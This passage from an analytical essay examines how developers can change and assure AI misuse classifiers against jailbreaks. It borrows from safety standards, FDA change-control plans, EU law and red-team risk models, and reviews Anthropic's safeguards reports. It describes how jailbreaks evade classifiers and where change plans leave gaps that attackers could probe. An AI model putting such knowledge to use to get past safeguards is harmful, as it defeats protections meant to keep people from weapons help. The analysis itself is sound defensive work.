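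Configuration records are the easiest part. The developer can store each version of the classifier as a file, together with its training data, threshold and test results. Retraining an old version may give slightly different weights, so the developer should keep the weights themselves. Restoring them can take minutes. But rollback is less reassuring than it is in a plant, where the tank's previous shutdown program was presumably safe enough to run. If a patch starts blocking ordinary questions about vaccines, going back to the previous classifier reopens the jailbreak that the patch was meant to close, which perhaps a growing number of people know how to use.

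The regulators' advice on combining changes is harder to follow. They recommend making only one software change at a time unless the team can show that the changes are independent, and they are firmer about this once a reactor contains fuel. Peng and colleagues' method changes both the training data and the threshold in one update, so a developer who finds a regression afterwards would not know which step caused it. Testing after each step would help find the cause, and it need not take much time because the steps are mostly automatic.

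Patching each jailbreak in a separate update causes more delay. Sangfor dealt with 15 new threats between April and June 2026, or about one every six days. If each update has to finish before the next begins, a two-day check fits between threats, but a two-week check creates a queue that never clears, and each threat stays open while it waits. At this rate, the whole analysis has to take less than a week. The alternative is to put several jailbreaks into one update, which makes the cause of a regression harder to find.

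### What the machine-learning documents add

On Lundteigen's reading, a developer trying to follow IEC 61508 for a classifier would have difficulty even before the first modification, at least until the next edition is published. Standards bodies have been working on separate documents to address this.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first class with existing functional safety standards. For the second, they can identify other methods to make up for what the standards lack. For the third, they cannot identify such methods. A neural classifier with millions of weights does not belong in the first class, and it belongs in the second only if somebody can show that tests and other measures provide enough assurance. The report is advisory and sets no binding test for a retrained model. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant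 to follow it with requirements, guidance and worked examples.

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and gives training data its own life cycle, from requirements through verification to maintenance. Applied to a misuse classifier, this would make the thousands of generated jailbreaks part of the safety work. Before training, someone would check that the jailbreaks represent the attack, that their labels are right and that the harmless examples cover the same subjects. This check would find problems while an impact analysis can still be specific, because people can read training examples but not model weights.

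Nuclear regulators have taken a simpler position. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says that its positions continue to apply to machine learning as operators consider using it in power plants. Taken literally, that makes every retraining a software change that needs independent review before use, with no exception for minor updates. In an operating reactor, it would also rule out any other software change to the same system at the same time. The regulators were writing about reactors, and nothing suggests that they considered a classifier that faces a new attacker every week.

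### Protection while the analysis goes on

A plant can tolerate the slow regime partly because it can stay safe while the engineers work. It can shut down, which removes the pressure and so the hazard. If it keeps running, engineers rely on compensating measures, which are temporary protections that make up for the part they have taken out of service. This is easier if the plant never depended on one device. HSE's *Control systems* advises that even a highly dependable control system does not remove the need for other layers of protection, including protection that works on a different principle, such as a relief valve.

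Suppose that engineers disable the tank's automatic shutdown for a week to change its software, and that the outlet valve is equally likely to shut in any week of the year. The chance that pressure climbs in that week is about one in 52, and the relief valve fails one time in ten, so the chance of a burst is about one in 520. That one week uses up nearly two years' worth of the tolerable risk. If the engineers post an operator at the inlet to close it by hand, and the operator also fails one time in ten, the chance falls to one in 5,200, or about a fifth of a year's tolerable risk. The week's work is then acceptable, provided the operator's mistakes are independent of the relief valve's failures.

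A developer with a broken classifier has several equivalents:

- It can withdraw the model from the affected subject, for example by refusing all advanced virology questions or passing them to a weaker model. This corresponds most closely to stopping production, and researchers who use the model lose the most by it.
- It can lower the classifier's threshold. This stops the jailbreak only if the jailbroken exchanges scored just under the old threshold, and a good jailbreak may score close to zero.
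- It can add a narrow rule that matches the text of the known jailbreak. Such rules are weak against altered attacks, but an engineer can work out in advance what a rule will block, so this is a change that the ordinary impact analysis can handle.
- It can put the slower, stronger classifiers that Anthropic runs over past traffic in front of live requests, at the price of computing costs and delay.
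- It can suspend the accounts that have used the jailbreak. This removes known attackers and leaves the weakness as it was.

A developer could respond within hours by using the narrow rule and a stronger classifier on live traffic, then remove these temporary measures after spending several days revalidating a retrained classifier. This resembles what a plant does, and it weakens the claim that every day of analysis is a day of full exposure.

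The tank differs from a classifier in how often the protection is needed. Repairing the shutdown doesn't make the outlet valve stick more often, but a working jailbreak attracts attackers, often within a day, as the Tensor Trust records suggest. If the tank's pressure climbed every day of the repair instead of once a year, the chance of a burst that week would be 7%, even with the relief valve and the operator in place. Compensating measures for a classifier therefore have to be much stronger than the plant calculation suggests, or the developer has to keep the jailbreak from spreading until it is fixed.

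Engineers may also have time to test a change before an accident happens. The 61508 Association guide uses the term process safety time for the period between a failure and the accident that follows if the safety function doesn't act. For the tank, this may be minutes. The attacker who most worries Anthropic needs help over weeks or months, which leaves time for several days of testing, though some of that period may have passed before anyone reports the jailbreak.

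Compensating measures are also changes to a safeguard. Refusing a whole subject can cut off a hospital laboratory that relies on the model, and a careless text rule can block safety researchers who are discussing the jailbreak. A plant writes its temporary procedures in advance so that it doesn't have to improvise. A developer that has already tested a lower threshold or a subject-wide refusal can switch it on within minutes of a jailbreak, instead of going unprotected for the first day while it does the analysis.

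## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

A developer can test a temporary refusal before any jailbreak appears. It can also prepare for the permanent repair by deciding in advance which kinds of change it will make and which tests each must pass, even though it can't know which jailbreak will come. If someone with the authority to approve changes accepts those decisions once, each later update needs only proof that it followed them, instead of the separate request and approval that IEC 61508 requires.

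Supporters of approving a range of changes in advance point out that heavily regulated industries already do this. Regulators approve medical software that manufacturers retrain after sale, and airlines load new navigation data every four weeks.

### Change plans for medical devices

Many medical devices need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell them. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works better for a hip implant than for software that improves each time its maker retrains it. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes together with the device.

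The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes its three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the device should then reach. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and deliver the update.
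- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) within a fixed margin of the original's. If a new version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again. But if the retrained software also turns out to predict emergencies before they start, the manufacturer can't sell it for that purpose without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

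The testing method matters as much as the change. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The manufacturer then needs a new application, even though the plan covered the retraining. The equivalent for a misuse classifier would be replacing the language model that decides which test answers count as harmful.

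Manufacturers have to stay within the device's intended use, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission. A plan can allow software that examines skin lesions to run on more smartphones, as long as their cameras meet a minimum specification. If the plan doesn't cover thermal cameras or use by patients without a doctor, the manufacturer must apply again before adding either. Changing the plan itself also generally requires authorisation. The FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, is only advice, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face seizure of its products or a court injunction.

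The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, which is especially useful for software that changes often. If each update could lose half a percentage point of sensitivity against the previous version, the device could be ten points less sensitive after 20 updates without failing a comparison with the version before it. Comparing it with the original would reveal the total loss.

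The manufacturer should also record and withhold any version that fails its tests. It can repeat the test only if the cause of the failure lies outside the plan. Otherwise, it could keep retraining until a poor version passed by luck. If each poor version had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Security patches and safety certificates

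Change plans suit improvements that a manufacturer can foresee, but security holes appear without warning. A safety certificate describes the product that assessors examined, so if the manufacturer patches the product every month, the certificate no longer matches the product in use. Leaving the product unpatched preserves the certificate but lets attackers exploit any hole found since the assessment.

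Anderson, Leverett and Clayton (2016), in *What will security standardisation and certification look like ten years from now*, studied how safety regulation would have to change as software spread through vehicles, medical devices and electrical equipment. They expected that regulators who had thought only about safety would also have to consider security. In a later paper, *Standardisation and Certification*, they ask how anyone can write code that will need security patches for 30 years.

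The FDA deals with part of this clash by exempting some patches from review. According to the National Law Review's summary of the flow chart in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer that changes software solely to strengthen cybersecurity must document its reasons but doesn't need a new 510(k), an application to sell a device on the grounds that it is equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer does need one if a software change creates a new risk of significant harm that the existing device doesn't adequately control. For devices already in use, the FDA classes most fixes for security holes as "cybersecurity routine updates and patches", which manufacturers generally don't have to report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FDA now also recommends designing devices so that patches can reach them promptly.

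This exemption makes sense because most security patches leave a device's medical function alone. A manufacturer can repair a heart monitor's network software without touching the part that recognises heart rhythms. A jailbreak patch also responds to an attack, and people may already be using the hole, but the attack targets the part of the misuse classifier that recognises misuse, so every patch changes the safety function.

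According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's cybersecurity review treats new encryption and new update mechanisms as changes that may affect cybersecurity. The agency considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to do so if the software's structure and connections stay the same. For a misuse classifier, retraining the algorithm is the change most likely to affect security, so a developer that copied the FDA's exemption would skip review of the updates that need it.

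Change plans don't clearly cover urgent safety repairs either. A 2024 FDA draft on plans for all kinds of device appears to class changes that address safety issues or recalls as unsuitable, according to a summary by the FDA Group, a consultancy. A plan for jailbreak patches would therefore be more permissive than the medical plans it is modelled on, because the developer would be asking for advance approval of emergency repairs as well as improvements.

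### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of certain regulated products. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a later change triggers a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification".

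Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so a developer whose engineers retrain a classifier themselves would probably have to rely on Article 3(23) instead and show that it had planned the retraining.

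A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could misuse it, so most misuse classifiers fall outside these rules. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment with which to compare later versions. The high-risk duties also don't apply until late 2027 or 2028. For misuse classifiers, the Act is therefore mainly a model of how to treat changes. However, Schnurr lists reconfigured filters, replacement guardrails and new safety thresholds among the changes that could alter a high-risk system's risk.

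He also describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and passes its scores to other systems, including one that uses them to decide when to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the warning system now receives scores that differ from those its maker used to validate it, so its performance may fall even though nobody has changed it.

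A cascade of classifiers has the same weakness. If a developer retrains the first classifier, the second receives a different selection of traffic. Each may pass its own tests while the two perform worse together, so a plan has to include tests of the whole safeguard.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers products with digital elements such as routers, is less strict about security updates. A security update that reduces risk without changing a product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification. According to Schnurr, the European Commission's draft guidance on the Act has manufacturers check whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. According to the compliance site Sorena, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that customers don't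 have to accept new features to get a fix.

This separation would help classifier developers too. A developer might want to release a jailbreak patch together with a change that lets more chemistry questions through. Releasing them separately would let the patch go out immediately while the other change waits for review.

### Navigation data and railway signals

Aircraft navigation computers use a database of runways, routes, radio beacons and landing procedures. Countries publish changes on a common 28-day cycle, so airlines load new data about 13 times a year. Instead of recertifying the navigation computer each time, regulators approve the data supplier's production process, including how it obtains data, checks it for corruption and corrects errors that users report. The industry standard for this process is RTCA DO-200B, known in Europe as ED-76A.

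A developer could likewise ask for approval of the process that turns a reported jailbreak into training examples, tests and a new classifier. The analogy with aviation is limited, because new training examples can change a classifier's verdicts on other inputs, whereas new runway coordinates don't change how the computer interprets coordinates. Experts may also disagree about whether a question on virus transmission is harmful, while a surveyor can measure a runway. The attack database that Chang and colleagues use instead of retraining is closer to the aviation case.

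Railway signalling separates the parts that change quickly from those that change slowly. The computers that keep trains apart may run for decades after a demanding safety approval, while the networks that carry their messages need regular security patches. EN 50159, the European standard for safety-related railway communication, covers messages that arrive late, corrupted, repeated, in the wrong order or from an impostor. The signalling computers check each message using safeguards such as sequence numbers, time stamps and codes. If the checks fail, the computers fall back to a safe state, which usually means stopping trains.

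Encryption that protects against outsiders can be kept in a separate layer. Engineers can then patch the encryption without getting the signalling logic approved again, provided they have shown that the logic stays safe whatever the encryption layer delivers.

A developer can't separate security from safety in a misuse classifier, because resisting attackers is its safety function. The developer can still separate fast changes from slow ones by keeping a thoroughly tested base classifier and adding a patch layer that can block requests but can't allow anything the base has blocked. Even a bad patch would then leave the base classifier's protection in place. The developer would still have to test whether a patch blocks harmless requests and whether retraining the patch layer has undone an earlier patch.

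### A change plan for a misuse classifier

Suppose a developer builds a classifier against biological weapons from a base classifier and a patch layer of text-matching rules and a smaller classifier. The original safeguard blocks 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The developer writes a plan and has outside experts approve it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Change | Status under the plan | Approval for each release |
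|---|---|---|
| Add a text rule to the patch layer | Allowed | Engineer on duty |
| Retrain the patch classifier on a new jailbreak | Allowed if the policy stays the same | Safety engineer who did not write the patch |
| Lower a threshold | Allowed within the limit on refusals | Safety engineer who did not write the patch |
| Raise a threshold, remove a rule, retrain the base classifier or exempt vetted customers | Allowed only in the forms the plan lists | Independent reviewers, after red-teamers have attacked the new version |
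| Change the policy, architecture or underlying model, or extend the classifier to images | Excluded | Full validation and a revised plan |

The plan also sets acceptance tests for every retrained patch classifier:

- On the new jailbreak, at most five of 1,000 unseen variants get through. A different language model writes these variants from the one that wrote the training examples.
- On each earlier type of jailbreak, the whole safeguard does no more than one percentage point worse than either the original or the previous version.
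- On 100,000 ordinary conversations, the safeguard blocks at most 150, compared with the original's 100.
- On 5,000 harmless questions from biology students, vaccine researchers and hospital laboratories, it blocks at most 50. Ordinary conversations contain too few such questions to reveal a problem with them.

Suppose a bounty hunter reports a jailbreak that hides questions in a fictional laboratory diary. Staff confirm that it works through text and that the existing policy already forbids the answers, so the plan applies. An engineer adds a narrow text rule within the first hour. The team then generates variants, retrains the patch classifier and runs the tests, which should take about three hours if the team matches the speed Anthropic reported. If the retrained classifier fails the tests, the text rule stays in place and the staff who handle changes outside the plan take over.

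If the new version passes these tests, the developer releases it to 1% of traffic for two hours, then to 10%, then to everyone. With a million conversations a day, the first stage covers about 830 of them. The old version would block about one of these, while a faulty version that blocked 5% would block about 40, which staff would notice. They wouldn't notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, so the first stage catches only large faults and can't replace the earlier tests. The CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024 went to customers all at once.

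Staged release leaves most traffic on the old classifier for several hours, but the text rule covers everyone in the meantime. The text rule also makes rollback safer. If refusals rise above a set level, the system automatically returns to the previous patch classifier but keeps the text rule, so the jailbreak stays blocked at least in its known form. The FDA includes criteria for rolling back an update among the questions manufacturers should consider, and the developer should test its rollback before needing it.

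### More review for loosening than for tightening

The plan slows down changes that loosen the classifier, partly because mistakes in them can do more harm and partly because those mistakes are harder to notice. A student whose question about vaccines gets no answer may complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon won't. The developer can therefore correct excessive blocking after release but has to look for dangerous gaps beforehand.

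When a change loosens the classifier, the independent reviewers would see which requests the old version blocked and the new one allows. Red-teamers would then concentrate on those requests and similar ones. If they found no successful attack in 300 varied attempts, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed, although real attackers might use different methods from the red-teamers. The developer could release the new version first to organisations it has vetted, and to everyone else only after some weeks.

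A team under pressure will be inclined to call any patch a tightening, so the developer can run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same harmful requests and list every one that only the old version blocked. If the list is longer than the plan permits, the update gets the heavier review, whatever the team intended.

Uneven review also makes patches easy to add and hard to remove. If a developer patched every six days, as often as Sangfor met new threats, and each patch raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.01 percentage points, that rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.7% in a year. Each patch would still look harmless when compared with the previous version.

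The plan's limit, measured against the original classifier, would allow only five patches, or about a month's worth. The team would then have to retrain the base classifier to recognise those five jailbreaks more precisely and remove the patches, which counts as loosening. Because loosening requires the heavier review, that review would have to happen every month, with reviewers already available. Developers do loosen classifiers, as one did with a biology classifier in August 2026, and a plan with no workable way to do so would push teams to keep bad patches or bypass the plan.

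### Attacks outside the plan

FDA plans can cover retraining on new patient data of "the same type and range of input signal". The manufacturer can describe that range because patients don't change their heart rhythms to deceive a monitor. The patients a hospital treats may be different in ten years, but the change is gradual and measurable, so a sample of recent patients is reasonable evidence about next month's patients.

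Attackers have good reason to step outside the tested range. If a developer tests only English conversations in which all the requests come from one account, an attacker might use a rare language or spread the questions over several accounts. Sangfor's pipeline failed on one new threat in 15, which gives a rough idea of how often inputs outside the tested range defeat a fixed process. But people seeking weapons advice would probably try harder to find a gap than people seeking gambling tips.

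Supporters can reply that the plan describes repairs, so nobody has to predict the attacks. A developer doesn't need to foresee the fictional laboratory diary to know that it will write variants of it, retrain the patch classifier and run the same tests. But when an attack exposes a fault in the classifier's design, the plan can provide only temporary measures, such as refusing a whole subject, to keep people safe while the developer goes through full validation.

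The acceptance tests can also go out of date while the plan stays the same. The plan should therefore require the team to add every confirmed jailbreak to the test collection, along with some variants that the team never uses for training. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about the data. The concern is greater for a classifier retrained 60 times a year, because the team learns something about what a test contains each time the classifier fails it.

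Publishing the plan creates another problem, which mostly doesn't arise with medical devices. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each change must reach, so that users know what to expect. Attackers would read a classifier's plan too, and could use it to look for jailbreaks that fall into the excluded category and so take longest to repair. The developer could publish the kinds of change and the limit on refusals, and show the test cases and response times only to its outside reviewers.

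A developer might try to avoid all these problems by writing a very broad plan. Schnurr observes that providers of high-risk systems can choose strategically how widely to define the initial assessment, which determines how much they must reassess later. A plan that allowed "any retraining needed to maintain protection" would cover every jailbreak, but approving it would give almost no assurance about the next version. The FDA guards against this by preferring plans with a few specific, testable changes, and it can reject a plan that is too vague or act against a manufacturer that ignores its approved plan. A developer that approves its own plan has no outside body to do either, and it will be most tempted to stretch the plan when a jailbreak that the plan doesn't cover is already in use.

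## The case for assuring the response process instead of each version

Under a change plan, trust still depends on the version, since each new classifier has to pass its tests. A developer could instead ask people to trust the organisation that makes the classifiers. It would have to show that its staff quickly learn of new jailbreaks and block them, and that they would withdraw the model if they couldn't. It could then replace any one classifier overnight without writing a new safety argument.

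### Safety cases that change in service

Engineers write a safety case for "a given application in a given environment". The phrase comes from a British defence standard, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies it to AI. While a model is too weak to help with a weapon, its developer can base the safety case on that weakness, and attackers hardly matter. Once the model is capable enough to help, the case has to rest on safeguards. The environment then includes everyone trying to get past those safeguards, and it changes whenever one of these people learns something.

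Traditional safety cases leave little room for continuous patching. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the usual view that engineers establish enough confidence at design time to approve a system, and that if they have to update the argument once the system is running, the argument was invalid to begin with. By that standard, a classifier patched every few days never had a valid safety case.

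An alternative came from aviation. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that engineers keep connected to the running system and revise as evidence arrives. In slides based on that work, Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, sets out a cycle of four activities, which would look roughly like this for a misuse classifier:

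1. Identify the doubtful points in the argument. One might be the claim that a skilled person needs at least 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak.
2. Monitor something measurable that bears on each doubt, such as the hours that bounty hunters report.
3. Analyse whether the measurement has crossed a threshold fixed beforehand, and adjust confidence in every claim that depends on it.
4. Respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

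Habli wants engineers to write some responses as rules that software can carry out. In one of his examples, the safety case assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density. If traffic exceeds it, the software deletes the branch of the argument that relied on the assumption. In another, an engineer receives an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, later tied measurements of performance in service to the risk model behind the safety case.

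*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models. It proposes a management system, much of it borrowed from self-driving cars, that links each claim to indicators and flags the claims that new evidence undermines. However, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul et al., 2025), a study of robots that work beside people, found that practical applications "remain scarce".

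### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The most detailed account of this argument for misuse safeguards is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). In it, a hypothetical developer runs an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and guards it with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for jailbreaks. The developer retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so a safety case for a single version would be out of date after a day.

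The developer first measures how much work the safeguards add for someone seeking harmful help. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Paid red-teamers then try to get them answered, in any order and with any method a novice could find or buy. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant) and records the time spent. Each red-teamer's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against hours of effort.

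Bans would disrupt this measurement, so the developer doesn't ban the red-teamers. Instead, it increases their recorded time by the delay a ban would have caused, which a separate red team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks. The combined curves give E(r), the time someone needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

Specialists supply the rest: the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), the chance of success after t days of work, p(t), and the distribution of how long people are willing to keep going, f(t). The yearly risk is

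R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long people persist. The developer calculates R without the assistant and again with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

The red-team results enter through p(t). Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day. With the unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

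p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The safeguards don't make any answer less useful in this model. They postpone it, and some people give up before they get it.

In an example with invented figures, one novice a year makes an attempt, and the safeguards double the time needed because the novice spends a day looking for jailbreaks for each day of useful answers. After 200 days, the guarded assistant has helped as much as the unguarded one would have after 100.

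| Days the novice persists | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 | 30% | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| 200 | 20% | 4% | 30% | 15% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 13.0% | 5.5% |

The safeguards cut the added chance of success from 11.1 percentage points to 3.6. About 60% of what remains comes from the 20% of novices who persist for 200 days, so further protection should focus on these novices, for example through bans that accumulate over a long project.

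### Adding the response time

These figures describe the safeguards only on the day of the test, so Clymer and colleagues add rules for what the developer must do afterwards. The red team keeps working, for months at a time, as long as the AI model is on sale, and may buy jailbreaks on black markets as a real attacker would. If the risk model predicts that risk will rise above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

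The published example uses a simulation to check whether one month is a short enough response time. In it, novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards fail completely. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed they would have without safeguards. The yearly risk climbs, crosses the limit after three months, and then levels off. A developer that acts within one month therefore stays below the limit, even if it can't repair the classifier and has to restrict access to the model.

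The argument no longer depends on which classifier is running. The developer claims that its tests give a cautious forecast of risk one month ahead, that the forecast is below the limit, and that it can correct any problem within that month. The red team's exercise also tests patching. During the exercise, the developer retrains the classifier after every three answers a red-teamer obtains, or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The threshold is three because the specialists judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers in a day. Without this rule, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list before the first patch, which a real novice would have no reason to do. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make variations of each one and give them to several red-teamers, so that one discovery provides more evidence about patching.

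The simulation assumes that the new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when, which is hard to accept. Successful attacks spread quickly in the Tensor Trust game, and if a published jailbreak drew in people who would otherwise never have tried, the risk would cross the limit sooner than the simulated three months. Rerunning the simulation with a surge of attempts after the jailbreak would be easy, and a reviewer should ask for that before accepting the one-month rule.

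Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that combining many cautious guesses could make a developer "cry wolf". They leave open how to handle threats that develop within days, when the developer probably couldn't patch in time.

### "1 day out of 5–10"

Anthropic decided in its 2025 safeguards report that it could not confidently put a number on the risk of catastrophe, because nobody has real statistics on AI helping people to build weapons. Instead, it estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that someone could find with an ordinary internet search, would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

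The company gave reasons for the figure but no calculation. It cited its red-teaming results, its plans for rapid response, and the limited reason people had to look for such jailbreaks, because the classifiers block a narrow range of subjects and legitimate users can apply for an exemption.

Access on one day in five would be alarming if one day were enough. But if an attacker needs help for weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes, the attacker would lose it again and again before finishing. The company promised to reassess the argument at least once a year, and listed developments that would make it look again sooner:

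- a change in how long attackers need access, or in how many potential attackers there are
- universal jailbreaks becoming publicly available
- leaked credentials from organisations with exemptions
- classifiers behaving differently on different products
- evidence that a universal jailbreak is worth more than the bounty pays for it

The black-market price of jailbreaks is a clever indicator. If black markets pay more than Anthropic does, people who find jailbreaks have a reason not to report them, and few bounty reports no longer suggest that the safeguards are working. If a change like this could materially weaken the safety argument, a named official had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. This is close to Habli's cycle, except that Anthropic published no thresholds, so the official had to judge what counted as material.

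### The share of time with a jailbreak open

A simple formula shows what the estimate requires. The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose usable jailbreaks appear at random at an average rate λ, and each stays open for an average time T, which is its exposure time. The average number open at any moment is λT, and the share of time with at least one open is

1 − e^(−λT)

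With one new jailbreak a month and an average of five days to close it, λT is 5/30, and at least one jailbreak is open about 15% of the time. If closing one takes 60 days on average, that rises to about 86%.

| Average time open | One jailbreak every three months | One a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 3% | 13% |
| 5 days | 5% | 15% | 51% |
| 10 days | 11% | 28% | 76% |
| 30 days | 28% | 63% | 99% |
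| 60 days | 49% | 86% | over 99% |

If one jailbreak appears a month, Anthropic's range of one day in ten to one day in five corresponds to closing each one in about three to seven days. That fits its plan to adjust classifiers within one to ten days, provided that jailbreaks don't appear much more often than monthly.

The exposed share depends on the average time to close a jailbreak, not on how the times vary around it. Suppose a team closes eleven out of every twelve jailbreaks in a day each, while the twelfth stays open for a year. The typical response takes a day, but the average is about 31 days, and with one jailbreak a month the exposed share is 65%. An assessor should therefore ask for the longest repair times as well as the typical ones.

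The calculation can also account for patches that open new holes. If a share p of patches does this, and each new hole also takes T to close, then one original jailbreak leads to an average exposure of T + pT + p²T + …, or T/(1 − p). Suppose two extra days of testing would raise T from 5 days to 7 and cut p to 2%. The average exposure would then be 7/0.98, or about 7.1 days, compared with 5/(1 − p) without the extra testing. The extra testing reduces average exposure only if p would otherwise exceed about 30%.

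How often real updates reopen old holes has to be measured, but the break-even value of p depends heavily on how long the test takes. Two hours of automated checks, about what Anthropic reported, would be worthwhile if they cut p to 2% from anything above about 4%. Two days of testing would also be easier to justify for a team that already takes 30 days, since the break-even value falls to about 8%. The formula ignores harmless requests that a hurried patch blocks, so it somewhat understates the value of testing. It also assumes that the jailbreak stays fully open during the test, which a temporary rule could partly prevent.

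### The commitments after the 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy behind its safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't follow alone. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and called the 2025 safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report". Anthropic kept several of its specific commitments about classifiers and weakened others.

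| Subject | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public universal jailbreaks | Available one day in 5–10, or less | Estimate quoted again in February; company now calls them rare |
| What an attacker needs | Dozens of answers over weeks or months | Unchanged |
| Reassessment | At least once a year | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Developments to watch | Published list | Nearly the same list in February |
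| Corrective action | Within 30 days, stated after the list | No deadline stated beside the February list |
| Searching past traffic for jailbreaks | Part of the plan | "De-emphasized" |

The missing deadline doesn't prove that the company dropped it, but a reader of the February argument can no longer tell how long a known problem may last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. This promise covers the classifier rather than the response process, so even a developer that relies heavily on that process has kept a minimum standard for each version. In February, Anthropic also said that it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers.

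The February report gives the first evidence on how the process performed. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. An average of more than 100 people a month had been trying to earn bounties, which now went up to $45,000. But the jailbreaks that they and outside red-teamers found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The company published no remediation times. The company should publish them because, as the table of exposed shares shows, the argument for assuring the process is sound if remediation takes 5 days but poor if it takes 60.

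Anthropic's decision to de-emphasise searching past traffic may matter more than the deadline. Bounties and forum monitoring find jailbreaks that someone wants to sell, publish or be paid for. A traffic search could also find one that its owner is quietly using. Anthropic said the results weren't actionable enough to make the search a priority. That may be so, but without the search the company relies more on attackers revealing their jailbreaks.

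Outsiders who accept a process in place of a version also need the process to stay the same long enough for them to judge it. Anthropic's (2026) change log lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May, and version 3.4 in July. Some of the edits were small clarifications, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on, and identified flexibility as its basic design principle. A developer can't easily defend frequent changes to its classifier by pointing to its process if the rules for that process also change every month or two.

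### Jailbreaks that nobody counted

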